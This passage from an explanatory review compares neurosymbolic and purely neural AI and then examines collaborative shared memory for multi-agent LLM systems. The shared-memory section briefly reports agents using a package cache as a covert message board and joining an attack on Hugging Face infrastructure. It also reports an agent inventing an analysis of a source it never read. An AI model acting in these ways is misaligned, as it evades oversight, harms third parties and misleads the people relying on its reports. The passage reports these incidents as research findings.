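The 313 results show how much research exists and what it covers, but not how often neurosymbolic systems outperform neural ones. Mättas and colleagues looked for papers on systems that combine neural and symbolic parts and left out purely neural work, so a paper in which a plain language model did very well would not appear. Researchers are also less likely to publish a combination that failed.

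The survey also records each method's drawbacks. The recurring ones are overhead, guarantees with a limited scope, the risk that a formal object such as a translated rule is wrong, and problems with deployment and governance. Results can also be hard to reproduce. Mättas and colleagues cite work showing that AI researchers still share software and experimental materials unevenly, and add that neurosymbolic results are especially sensitive to implementation details because two very different parts have to work together.

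### Comparisons with black-box models

Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) give a more critical review in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024, discarded those that did not fit their definition, and compared the remaining methods with black-box models, meaning networks whose workings people cannot inspect.

Delvecchio and colleagues found that researchers often test a new neurosymbolic method on synthetic data or toy tasks tailored to the method's features. They consider such tests unsuitable for comparisons. They also found that different papers reported substantially different results for the same black-box models on WN18RR, a benchmark on which programs predict missing links between word meanings, such as "a spaniel is a kind of dog". A new method's lead may therefore depend on which of these results its inventors chose to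 compare it with.

On more realistic tasks, the results were mixed:

| Task | Neurosymbolic method compared with a neural one |
|---|---|
| Finding relations between people, places and organisations in long documents | Clearly better on one data set, about equal on others |
| Checking factual claims against written evidence | Notably less accurate |
| Detecting misleading combinations of text and pictures | A few points worse |
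| Playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must do things in the right order | Learned to play where conventional methods failed |

The two losses may have little to do with symbols. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute the weaker fact-checking to a small training set, and they suspect that the better detector of misleading posts had a more advanced vision model. Differences like these could also explain some of the neurosymbolic wins. The video game is perhaps the best evidence for symbols, because the program built an explicit record of the game's stages and used it to decide what to try next, while ordinary trial and error rarely finds a long sequence of correct moves.

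Papers from before 2025 cannot show how neurosymbolic systems compare with today's language models. The most useful experiments for this comparison test the same language model with and without a symbolic program.

### Working out family relations

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, ran such an experiment on CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relations. A typical question might read: "Anna's brother is Ben. Ben's father is Carl. Carl's sister is Diana. How is Diana related to Anna?" The version with a program works like this:

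1. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turns each sentence into a formal relation, such as father(Ben, Carl).
2. A program written by a person combines the relations. It first infers that Carl is also Anna's father, and then that a father's sister is an aunt.
3. The program returns "aunt".

One version of the system used a program, while the other had the same model reason step by step in ordinary language. The version with the program stayed accurate as the questions needed more steps, while the other fell behind. The same pattern appeared on CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of coloured blocks.

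Errors that compound over long tasks could explain this. A model that gets each combination right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get a chain of ten right about 60% of the time. The program makes no such errors. The model can still misread a sentence, but these sentences are short and easy.

Unlike most comparisons, the experiment kept the language model and the questions the same. However, a person had already decided which relations mattered and had written the rules for combining them. The program also had gaps, and in one case it could not derive an answer even though the model had extracted every relation correctly. When the researchers looked at ChatGPT writing its own program for a CLEVR question, the code was wrong, and they warn that wrong code can be worse than no program. Models have since become much better at programming, so they probably make such errors less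 often. They have probably also become better at written reasoning, which would make the program less useful.

Stein and colleagues also compared two kinds of neurosymbolic system: older ones, whose networks learn each task from scratch, and ones that combine a prompted language model with a program. The best trained system led by 31 percentage points at identifying leaves, by 25 at reading handwritten arithmetic and by 11 at adding five handwritten digits. The best prompted model led by 39 points on family relations and by 15 on the coloured blocks. In the four tasks for which the researchers plotted results by model size, larger prompted models narrowed or closed the gap.

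Some of the trained systems' leads came partly from right answers based on wrong symbols. Among the questions that only the trained system answered correctly, it had also identified the right symbols in 16% of the leaf cases, 14% of the coloured-block cases and none of the family cases. In one family story, it made up the claim that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which happened to lead to the right answer. Such errors are likely to matter when the inputs change. Slight noise in the pictures lowered the trained systems' scores by 21 points on one data set and 11 on another, compared with six points on each for the prompted models.

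### Financial questions

A neurosymbolic system can also improve a great deal for reasons that have little to do with its rules. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, describe a system that answers questions about company accounts. They tested it in three versions:

| Version | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| A language model with passages found by a search program | 52.4% |
| The same model as an agent with a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
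| The same agent with financial rules in its instructions | 94.7% |

Of the 42-point difference between the first and last versions, 38 points came with the agent and its tools, before the researchers added any financial rules. The search program had found only about two thirds of the relevant passages, so web search may have helped simply by providing missing information. Running Python counts as symbolic under the survey's definition, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the extra documents.

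The financial rules account for the remaining 4.3 points. An automated process translated accounting principles into formal logic, for example that the current ratio equals current assets divided by current liabilities. The system then added plain-English versions of these rules to the agent's instructions, where a neural network read them as text. No solver applied the rules to the agent's answers, so the agent could ignore them.

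It's also unclear whether they contributed anything. For every search method the researchers tried, the share of questions with a relevant passage among the top three results is a multiple of one twenty-first. This suggests that the test had about 21 questions, in which case the 4.3-point difference between 90.4% and 94.7% is roughly one question. If each version answered a separate sample of questions, researchers would need about 580 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it were real. They would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions, but probably still far more than 21. The wording of the instructions also changed in other ways, and another language model did the grading.

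The last version may even be harder to audit. Akinfaderin and Subramanian told the agent to check its calculations against the rules but to leave the rule numbers and the details of the check out of its answer, so that the answer would look like a professional report. As a result, a reader could not tell which rules the agent had applied, if any.

A better test would run the same agent three times: without the rules, with the rules as text, and with a solver that rejects answers violating them. The difference between the last two would show what the solver adds.

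### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the answers in advance. Supporters of symbolic methods have long considered such puzzles a good test, because a short program can often express the rule.

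In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that accounts for the example grids. It changes promising candidates and keeps the better ones, guided by built-in pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting. It solved 13.33% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the two together scored 31.53%.

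These are the scores next to some others:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot alone | 13.33% | Public evaluation set |
| NVARC alone | 24.03% | Private set, 2025 |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard |
| A small neural network trained from scratch | 35.69% | Public leaderboard, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.08% | Semi-private set |
| Language-model agents that write and test programs | 87.22% | Public leaderboard, 2026 |
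| Fields Model, winner in 2026 | 91.25% | Private set, 2026 |

The NVARC score comes from ARC Prize (2025), and the Claude Opus 4.8 score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores for the small network and the winner. The systems solved different sets of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone. The results are consistent with this, although the two separate scores come from different sets of puzzles. If AlexNot and NVARC failed independently, at least one would solve about 34% of the puzzles. Their combined score of 31.53% is close to that, which suggests that they solve largely different puzzles. But two neural networks might complement each other in the same way, so the result does not show that the second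 system had to be symbolic.

The combination is now far behind. Even the small network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, does better. AlexNot's remaining advantage is cost. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more than five times as many puzzles, but it cost $2.74 per puzzle, about 78,000 times as much as AlexNot.

Some of the leading systems also rely on programs, so their results do not settle the matter in favour of purely neural methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the agents that scored 87.22%. Several of them work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

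Running a program on the examples takes little compute and rules out any program that fails to reproduce one of them. A program that passes can still be wrong. If every example contains a single blue square that moves to the right, the programs "move blue squares right" and "move every square right" will both pass, but they will give different outputs when the input contains a red square.

Frieder attributes the success to many complementary choices in design and training, not just to program testing. The system also uses a model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. Measuring the effect of running the programs would require a test in which the same agents write them but do not run them.

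### Reworded problems

The best-known evidence against purely neural reasoning comes from tests that slightly change a problem. Mättas and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who altered school arithmetic problems and found that language models became less accurate, even when the logical structure stayed the same. Some versions added an irrelevant detail. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

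In a second test that the survey cites, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely as the number grew. Critics replied that the test partly measured how long an answer a model could write. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs require 32,767 moves, and a model could reach its output limit before it finished listing them. A model could succeed when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves.

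The Tower of Hanoi is a good argument for symbolic execution, since a short program can follow the procedure for as long as necessary, but the kiwi problem is not. A model that wrongly excludes the five small kiwis will write the program 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, and the computer will print 185 instead of 190. The mistake occurs when the model translates the problem into code, before the symbolic component runs. Neither test included a neurosymbolic system, so Mättas and colleagues treat both as reasons to investigate neurosymbolic methods rather than as evidence that they work.

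These tests used models that are now obsolete, and current models do far better on unfamiliar problems. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of new games by playing them. In its better set-up, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. But the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that models are still sensitive to wording.

### Mathematics

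A symbolic component should help most in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify a correct answer with near certainty. Purely neural systems have also made their most surprising progress there.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. AlphaProof uses a language model to suggest steps of a proof in Lean, which accepts or rejects each step, while a search program decides which lines of proof to pursue. It learned by attempting millions of formal problems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof worked on some of them for up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all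 six.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Neither used a proof checker, and human experts graded the answers.

The result showed that a language model can reason correctly through an olympiad proof without a proof checker. It wasn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the problems were different, the language models were a year newer, and nobody equalised the computing power. A checker could still be useful for longer proofs, since olympiad proofs are short enough for a person to grade in an hour or so.

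In 2026, AI systems began to solve some of the most famous open problems. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal mentions two larger results: OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

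In a system of this kind, the neural network supplies the ideas and Lean checks the proofs. Lean cannot generate the idea for a construction that might make a fluid's speed infinite. If its kernel were given random strings of symbols, it would keep rejecting them correctly but would never produce anything interesting.

The checker makes it practical to use a network that is usually wrong. Suppose 10,000 agents each attempt a proof, and each has a one in a thousand chance of success. About ten proofs will be correct, and Lean can find them without anyone reading the rest. If another language model did the checking and wrongly accepted 1% of the bad proofs, it would pass about 100 bad proofs along with the ten good ones, so only about one in eleven accepted proofs would be correct. The network's error rate is the same in both cases, but Lean rejects the bad proofs. According to Faisal, the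 ARC Prize team also stresses formalisation and thinks the year showed that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has put them into formal terms.

Leading developers also use proof checkers in training, so even the language models that won gold without using a checker may have gained some of their skill from one. Comparing a finished model with and without Lean would miss that part of Lean's contribution. Measuring it would require training a second model without any formally checked examples, which is far too expensive for most researchers.

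Mathematics is also unusually favourable to checkers, since its problems have exact statements and a failed attempt costs only computing time.

### The argument from scale

The best reply from advocates of neural systems is that larger and better-trained models acquire the advantages of symbolic methods. On this view, a hand-built symbolic component helps current models, but later models can do the same thing unaided. The component then becomes an obstacle because it allows only the kinds of reasoning its designers thought of. Richard Sutton makes this kind of objection to "manually crafted" elements.

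The history of ARC-AGI-2 fits this argument fairly well. AlexNot's designers built in its concepts of movement and counting, and it is now far behind models that nobody built for grid puzzles. The olympiad fits too, since general language models overtook a specialised formal system within a year. So do the results of Stein and colleagues, in which prompted models, as they got larger, caught up with specially trained networks. However, those prompted models still passed their symbols to a program, so size replaced the specialised training but not the program.

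ARC-AGI-3 provides the strongest evidence for absorption. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning. While playing, it wrote notes in a compact notation it had invented, recording the positions of objects, the rules of the game and the next moves in order. A plan might read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize describes this as a symbolic model of the game that Astra built as it played. Astra read the notes itself and continued playing, without a separate program to execute them, so the network seems to have taken over both inventing and using the symbols.

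When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and compare the predictions with what happened in the game. An engineer might have put these parts into a neurosymbolic system, but here the language model chose and wrote them itself.

This makes it hard to say which side the result supports. The same dispute arose in 2024, when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, solved about half the puzzles in a public ARC-AGI-1 test by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each one. Some people credited the interpreter. A commenter in the online discussion *LLM + interpreter is considered neurosymbolic rather than just ‘scale.’* objects that, by the same logic, evolution failed to produce intelligent software engineers, because they program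 much worse without an interpreter.

The comparison is fair as far as intelligence goes, since someone who uses a calculator well may be just as clever as someone who does the sum mentally. But having the calculator matters for reliability. A company that sends invoices wants to know how many will be wrong with and without the calculator, and doesn't need to decide which part of the system deserves the credit.

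Scaling also helps less when a task needs exact results every time. A larger model may add long columns of figures correctly 99.9% of the time, but an ordinary program is faster, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same result on every run. Improving the model doesn't remove this advantage, and developers have little reason to make a network do arithmetic itself when it can call a calculator. The advantage is limited to the calculation, however, and a better model is still the main hope for choosing the right figures to add.

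Larger models seem to be taking over the work of the people who used to design the symbolic part. In CLUTRR a person wrote the program, and in AlexNot people supplied the basic concepts. In Frieder's system, the agents write a new program for each puzzle. This removes the old objection that somebody has to write all the rules by hand, but it weakens one reason for wanting rules, which is that a program written and tested by a person is independent of the model that uses it. If the model also writes the program, a single misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the test meant to catch it.

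## What collaborative memory is and why it might help

Solvers, proof checkers and generated programs help an agent with its current answer, but they do not pass on what it has learned to the next agent. Collaborative memory, also called shared memory, is meant to pass this knowledge on through a lasting store that several agents write to and read from. Each memory entry is usually a few sentences of ordinary text with a record of where they came from.

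### How it differs from other kinds of memory

AAIF's *Agent memory* points out that developers use the word "memory" for several things that work differently and fail differently. Suppose an airline's payments agent discovers that the bank rejects refunds to expired cards. What happens to this finding depends on where it goes:

- The context window is the text that a language model can take into account at one time. The finding is there once the agent has read the bank's reply, but it is lost when the session ends, or earlier if the software condenses a long session and leaves it out.
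- Private memory lasts between sessions, but only one agent reads it. The payments agent will have the finding next week and the bookings agent will not.
- Document retrieval searches a collection, such as the airline's policies, that agents normally only read. It helps only if somebody has already written about expired cards.
- A message goes to a recipient the sender has chosen. An agent that starts work a month later never receives it.
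- With shared memory, the payments agent writes the finding down once, without knowing who will need it, and any agent with permission can find it later.

The boundaries of collaborative memory are loose. A document collection becomes a shared memory as soon as agents can add to it, and *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) observes that most real systems combine private working memory with a few shared items. Shared memory would still be needed with larger context windows. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger window lets an agent read more but does not determine which agents may read a fact or which version of it is current.

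### Blackboards, tuple spaces and termites

The idea is older than language models. In the blackboard systems of the 1980s, separate expert programs worked on one problem by reading and changing a common database, the blackboard. It held the data and partial solutions, and a control unit decided which program ran next (Han and Zhang, 2025). Each program could work without any information about the others. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang rebuilt this design with language models. One agent criticises what is on the board, another looks for contradictions and a third removes useless messages. The agents have no private memory, since everything is on the board. Unlike a blackboard, which normally serves a single problem, a collaborative memory carries findings from one problem to the next.

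Linda, a coordination language by David Gelernter and Nicholas Carriero, made the common store more general. One program puts a short record into a "tuple space", for example ("refund", 4711, "rejected"), and another takes out a record that fits a pattern, such as any record beginning with "refund". The two programs need not run at the same time. Present-day agent memories usually search by similarity of meaning instead of by exact pattern, so they can find a relevant entry that uses different words, but they can also return an irrelevant one that uses similar words.

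Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Biologists first used the term for termites, which build nests by responding to what other termites have already built. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do something similar. In one version, one agent had to compute the digit sum of 861298, another that of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number, and nobody told them that other agents existed. They had only a "workspace" for storing intermediate results, which they in fact shared. Both agents reported the right product in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When the agents had separate workspaces, they never both reported the right product.

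Agents can also turn a medium into shared memory without anyone intending it. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environments had used a software package cache as a message board in July 2026. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

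### From one user's question to another's answer

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, give one of the most complete designs for a store that serves several people as well as several agents. In one of their tests, a user asked which individual was facing a criminal trial over cryptocurrency. The answer then went through a full cycle:

1. **Write.** Once an agent had answered, a language model turned the exchange into an entry with a short key ("Who is facing a criminal trial related to cryptocurrency fraud?") and a longer value, which named Sam Bankman-Fried, the former head of the exchange FTX.
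2. **Record of origin.** The system attached the time, the user, the agents that had contributed and the resources they had used, such as tools, databases or collections of articles. Nobody can change this record afterwards.
3. **Storage.** The entry went into the shared tier, which other users' agents can search. A separate private tier holds entries for one user only. The language model has different instructions for each tier: for the shared one, it must keep only generally useful knowledge and remove anything specific to the user.
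4. **Permission check.** When a second user asked a related question, the system considered only entries that this user and the agent serving them were allowed to see.
5. **Retrieval.** It compared the question with the keys of those entries by meaning and picked up to ten from each tier.
6. **Use.** The entries went into the agent's context window. The agent's instructions were to check its memories first and use its tools only if those were not enough.

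The second user had asked who was linked to FTX and accused of misusing customer funds. The stored entry contained the answer, so the agent did not need to run a new news search.

Margalit and colleagues put the search before the permission check, which can matter for users with few permissions. If the ten best matches are all forbidden, a system that checks permissions afterwards returns nothing unless it searches further, even if the eleventh match is permitted and useful.

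### Who may read an entry

The permission check uses two lists that administrators can change at any time. One records which agents each user may call, and the other which resources each agent may use. Rezazadeh and colleagues treat both as graphs, meaning sets of links. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, entry *m* is readable only if

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*).

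*A*(*m*) is the set of agents that made the entry, and *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents the user may call at time *t*. *R*(*m*) is the set of resources behind the entry, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set the serving agent may use at that time. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The user must therefore have permission to call every agent that made the entry, and the serving agent must have permission to use every resource behind it. If the entry is private, only the user whose question produced it may read it.

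Suppose Maya and Tom work for the airline, and both may call the bookings agent and the payments agent. The bookings agent may use the bookings database and the payments ledger, while the payments agent may use only the ledger. The shared tier has two entries:

- Entry 1, which the bookings agent made from the bookings database: "Flight 12 on May 3 was cancelled."
- Entry 2, which the payments agent made from the ledger: "The bank rejects refunds to expired cards."

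The airline then withdraws Tom's permission to call the payments agent.

| User and serving agent | Readable before | Readable after |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, bookings agent | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Maya, payments agent | 2 | 2 |
| Tom, bookings agent | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Tom, payments agent | 2 | Tom cannot call this agent |

The payments agent can never read entry 1 because it isn't allowed to use the bookings database. Tom can no longer read entry 2, even through the bookings agent, because the payments agent made it. The system compares each entry's stored record of origin with the current permissions at every read, so nobody has to search the store for entries to delete, and Tom can read entry 2 again if he gets his permission back. If the airline had instead barred the bookings agent from the ledger, Maya and Tom would both have lost access to entry 2 through that agent but could still have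 read it through the payments agent.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be in Tom's case, since he can still reach the same conclusion by asking the bookings agent to look in the ledger. In other cases it may be too lax. Suppose the bookings agent reads entry 2 and, without opening the ledger, writes a new entry, "Ask for a new card before refunding". If the system lists no resource for the new entry, every agent passes the resource test because there is nothing to compare. To prevent this, the system has to carry the ledger over from entry 2's list of resources to the new entry's.

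Comparing the sets is a symbolic check that is sound with respect to the recorded agents and resources, but it does not cover what a user typed. If Maya mentions a passenger's illness, only an instruction to the language model to remove such details keeps it out of the shared tier. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still hallucinate or breach a policy.

### What provenance records

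The permission rule works only because each entry has a record of its origin, or provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards organisation W3C, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people" that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge the data's quality and reliability.

For agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the source type, the time, the author and its confidence, the supporting evidence and what the author did to it, and every later change. It also recommends separating observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. "The bank returned an error for this refund" is an observation. "The bank rejects refunds to expired cards" is an inference, possibly from a single case. If the store keeps only the inference, a later reader can't tell how much evidence supports it.

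*MemLineage* (2026) describes a stricter record, which lists the earlier entries that a new entry derives from and includes a fingerprint of the original source. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the source data, and it would almost certainly be different if anyone changed that data. A digital signature covers the whole record and can prove that nobody has altered the entry since its author signed it, but it can't prove that the entry is correct.

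Existing products differ widely in what they keep. According to the comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Supermemory stores the passage each memory came from, while Memobase overwrites old values and deletes the sources.

### Four claims about reliability

The case for shared memory consists of four claims, and each depends on something that a common store does not provide by itself:

| Claim | Premise |
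|---|---|
| Agents reuse what others have established | Agents record their findings and look for them, and the findings are true and up to date |
| Agents act on one consistent state | Changes reach every agent in time, and there is a rule for settling contradictions |
| Agents correct each other | They make different mistakes, or at least one of them checks the source |
| People can trace errors to their source | The records are complete and show which entries affected an action |

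### Reusing what others have found

Reusing a finding from memory saves an agent the work of producing it again but doesn't make the finding more reliable, since any error in the original steps carries over. Reliability improves if somebody confirms the finding, because later agents can then use the confirmed result instead of repeating steps that might go wrong.

A correct entry can also go out of date. In the one about Bankman-Fried, he "is facing a criminal trial", but a jury convicted him in November 2023, so an agent that relied on the entry now would be wrong.

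Agents must also look in the store at the right time. In an experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs when their instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that sentence, they did so in only one run. In the rest, they had looked only at the start, when the store was empty. The store worked equally well in both cases, so the difference came entirely from when the agents checked it.

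### Acting on one consistent state

*Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, makes a strong version of this claim, that shared memory ensures all agents cooperate using consistent information. But a common store ensures only that the agents read from the same place. They may read at different times, and the store may contain contradictory entries.

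Yu and colleagues divide the missing premise into two rules. One determines when a new entry becomes visible to other agents, and in what order they see several new entries. The other determines what an agent should do when it finds conflicting versions. Chip designers have had precise rules of the first kind for decades, but Yu and colleagues found no formal definition of consistency for the memory of several agents. Conflicts are also harder to detect between agents. Two processors conflict when they write to the same address, but whether "Refunds take five days" conflicts with "Passengers get their money within a week" depends on whether the five days include a weekend.

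In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, for example, two agents working on different number sequences both stored their results under the name "eighth_term". The second result, 77, replaced the first, 52. When the first agent read its entry back, it judged 77 incorrect and submitted 52, which it could do because it had worked out the answer itself.

Even a perfectly consistent store does not update what agents have already read. If an agent copies the refund limit into its context window and another agent changes the entry five minutes later, the first agent will keep using the old limit until it reads the entry again. Agents also cannot simply prefer the newest entry because, as AAIF notes, a recent guess should not override an older decision that somebody approved.

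### Correcting each other

The usual argument for correction is a majority vote. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if two or three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The figure approaches zero as the number of agents grows, which is a case of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is right more often than wrong, they choose between exactly two options, and neither other voters nor outside factors influence them. A shared memory violates the last assumption because its purpose is to influence everyone who reads it.

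If all the errors come from one false entry that every agent repeats, the three agents are wrong together 10% of the time and the vote doesn't reduce the error rate. More realistically, suppose the entry is false in 5% of cases and every agent repeats it, while independent mistakes in the remaining cases bring each agent's error rate to 10%.

| Number of agents | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, with the shared entry |
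|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The vote removes the independent mistakes but not the errors in the 5% of cases where the entry is false. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the share of cases in which a common influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

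Language models tend to get the same questions wrong even without a shared memory. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such votes contain about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, even when the sentences were ambiguous. But better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

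In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a false entry affects an agent that reads it. Teams of six agents wrote to a store, and another agent then answered questions from the store alone. When the store contained one false entry and no true entry on the same point, the reader repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The reader had no other source, so this result is less damning than it sounds. When the store also contained a true entry, only 15% of the answers gave just the false value, and another 29% gave both. So a false entry does less harm when the store also holds a true one.

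The same study shows how a shared memory can fill with entries that agree with each other but add no evidence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 proposed 8.3 entries per run when they could read the memory and 2.2 when they could not, so about three quarters of what they proposed with access came from reading it. Reading did not create new falsehoods in this test, since the number of false entries was 28 with access and 27 without. But anyone who counted entries to judge how well supported a claim was would have counted many of the same observations several times.

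Agents can correct each other without voting if one of them checks the original source. Shared memory helps because one agent's correction reaches all the others, whereas agents with private memories would each have to find their own mistake. If ten agents read a false shared entry and each has an independent 20% chance of checking it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. However, checking requires the lookups that reusing memory is supposed to avoid. Rezazadeh and colleagues tell their agents to use tools only when their memories are insufficient, and a false entry that fully answers the question looks sufficient.

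### Tracing an error

Suppose the airline sends a refund to the wrong account. With good records, an auditor can trace the refund back to the entry the agent read, the earlier entry it came from, and the customer email that another agent misread. The auditor can also work forwards from the misreading to every other entry and payment that depended on it. Ordinary logs make this second search difficult because they are organised by session, and the error may have spread over many sessions.

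To trace how one entry led to another, the system must record each read as well as each write, and each entry must name the entries it came from. Rezazadeh and colleagues attach a list of agents and resources to each entry, which is enough for checking permissions but not for this kind of tracing.

Even complete records show only what information an agent was given, which may not be what influenced its answer. In an example from Rezazadeh and colleagues, the system was asked to identify a Silicon Valley figure associated with the rise of AI, and was given a stored entry about the news site TechCrunch's criticism of Meta. The entry did not mention that person. An auditor relying on the log alone would list it as a source of the answer, although it probably contributed nothing.

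### Deciding what becomes shared

All four claims become weaker as the share of false entries in the store rises. However, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that they concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing, repairing or removing it.

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the choice of entries as a process of selection, by analogy with breeding. Agents produce many candidate memories, something determines which of them survive, and the survivors shape how later agents behave. A system whose designers never thought about this still selects, since its default settings decide what stays. They distinguish four arrangements:

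| What decides | What it favours | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every candidate stays | Ease of use | False entries persist |
| Automatic enforcement of principles that people wrote | Compliance on a large scale | Gaps in the principles |
| Tests or scores | Measurable performance | Entries that score well without being good |
| Approval by a person or committee | Sound judgement and distinct roles for agents | Delay, and the approver's own bias or ignorance |

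Cuadros and colleagues do not rank these. They recommend automatic tests for qualities that a test can measure, and human approval for the rest. They also warn against sharing too much. A critic and a planner that absorb all the same lessons may become so similar that the critic misses the planner's mistakes. This is the same problem that one bad shared entry causes for a majority vote, but here it comes from sharing too many entries. If agents share too little, each repeats errors that others have already made.

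Cuadros and colleagues draw their evidence from a single working system whose operator approves its shared principles. Before formal review began, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. After review began, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a new principle that agents should abstain rather than make things up. They say this illustrates how such a process can work but does not show that it works better than the alternatives.

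Li and colleagues compared several automatic rules. One admitted a claim only if it had two sources that did not look like copies of each other. With Claude Opus 5 as the agents, this rule admitted 25% of the false claims and only 11% of the true ones, because many true claims had only one source, while a reworded copy of a false claim could pass as a second source. If one in twenty candidate claims were false, about one in nine stored claims would be false, which is worse than with no filter. A rule that admitted claims from recent, authoritative sources did better, admitting 12% of the false claims and 35% of the true ones. With the same mix of candidates, it would reduce the false share from 5% to just under 2%. But this rule relied on how sources were labelled, and when the researchers marked a reworded falsehood as an official register document, the reader adopted it 70% of the time.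 The scenarios were fictional and deliberately difficult, so the rates would differ elsewhere.

Human approval is slow. If a hundred agents each propose ten entries a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each entry, the reviews take more than 33 hours a day. Cuadros and colleagues propose reducing this load by separating four kinds of memory: an agent's private notes, the temporary state of a project, an archive of old material, and the lessons that all agents should follow. Only the lessons need full review. If a reviewer later finds that a lesson is wrong, the system would mark it as superseded and keep it, so that the next agent to propose it can find out why it failed.

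## What shared memory has improved in tests

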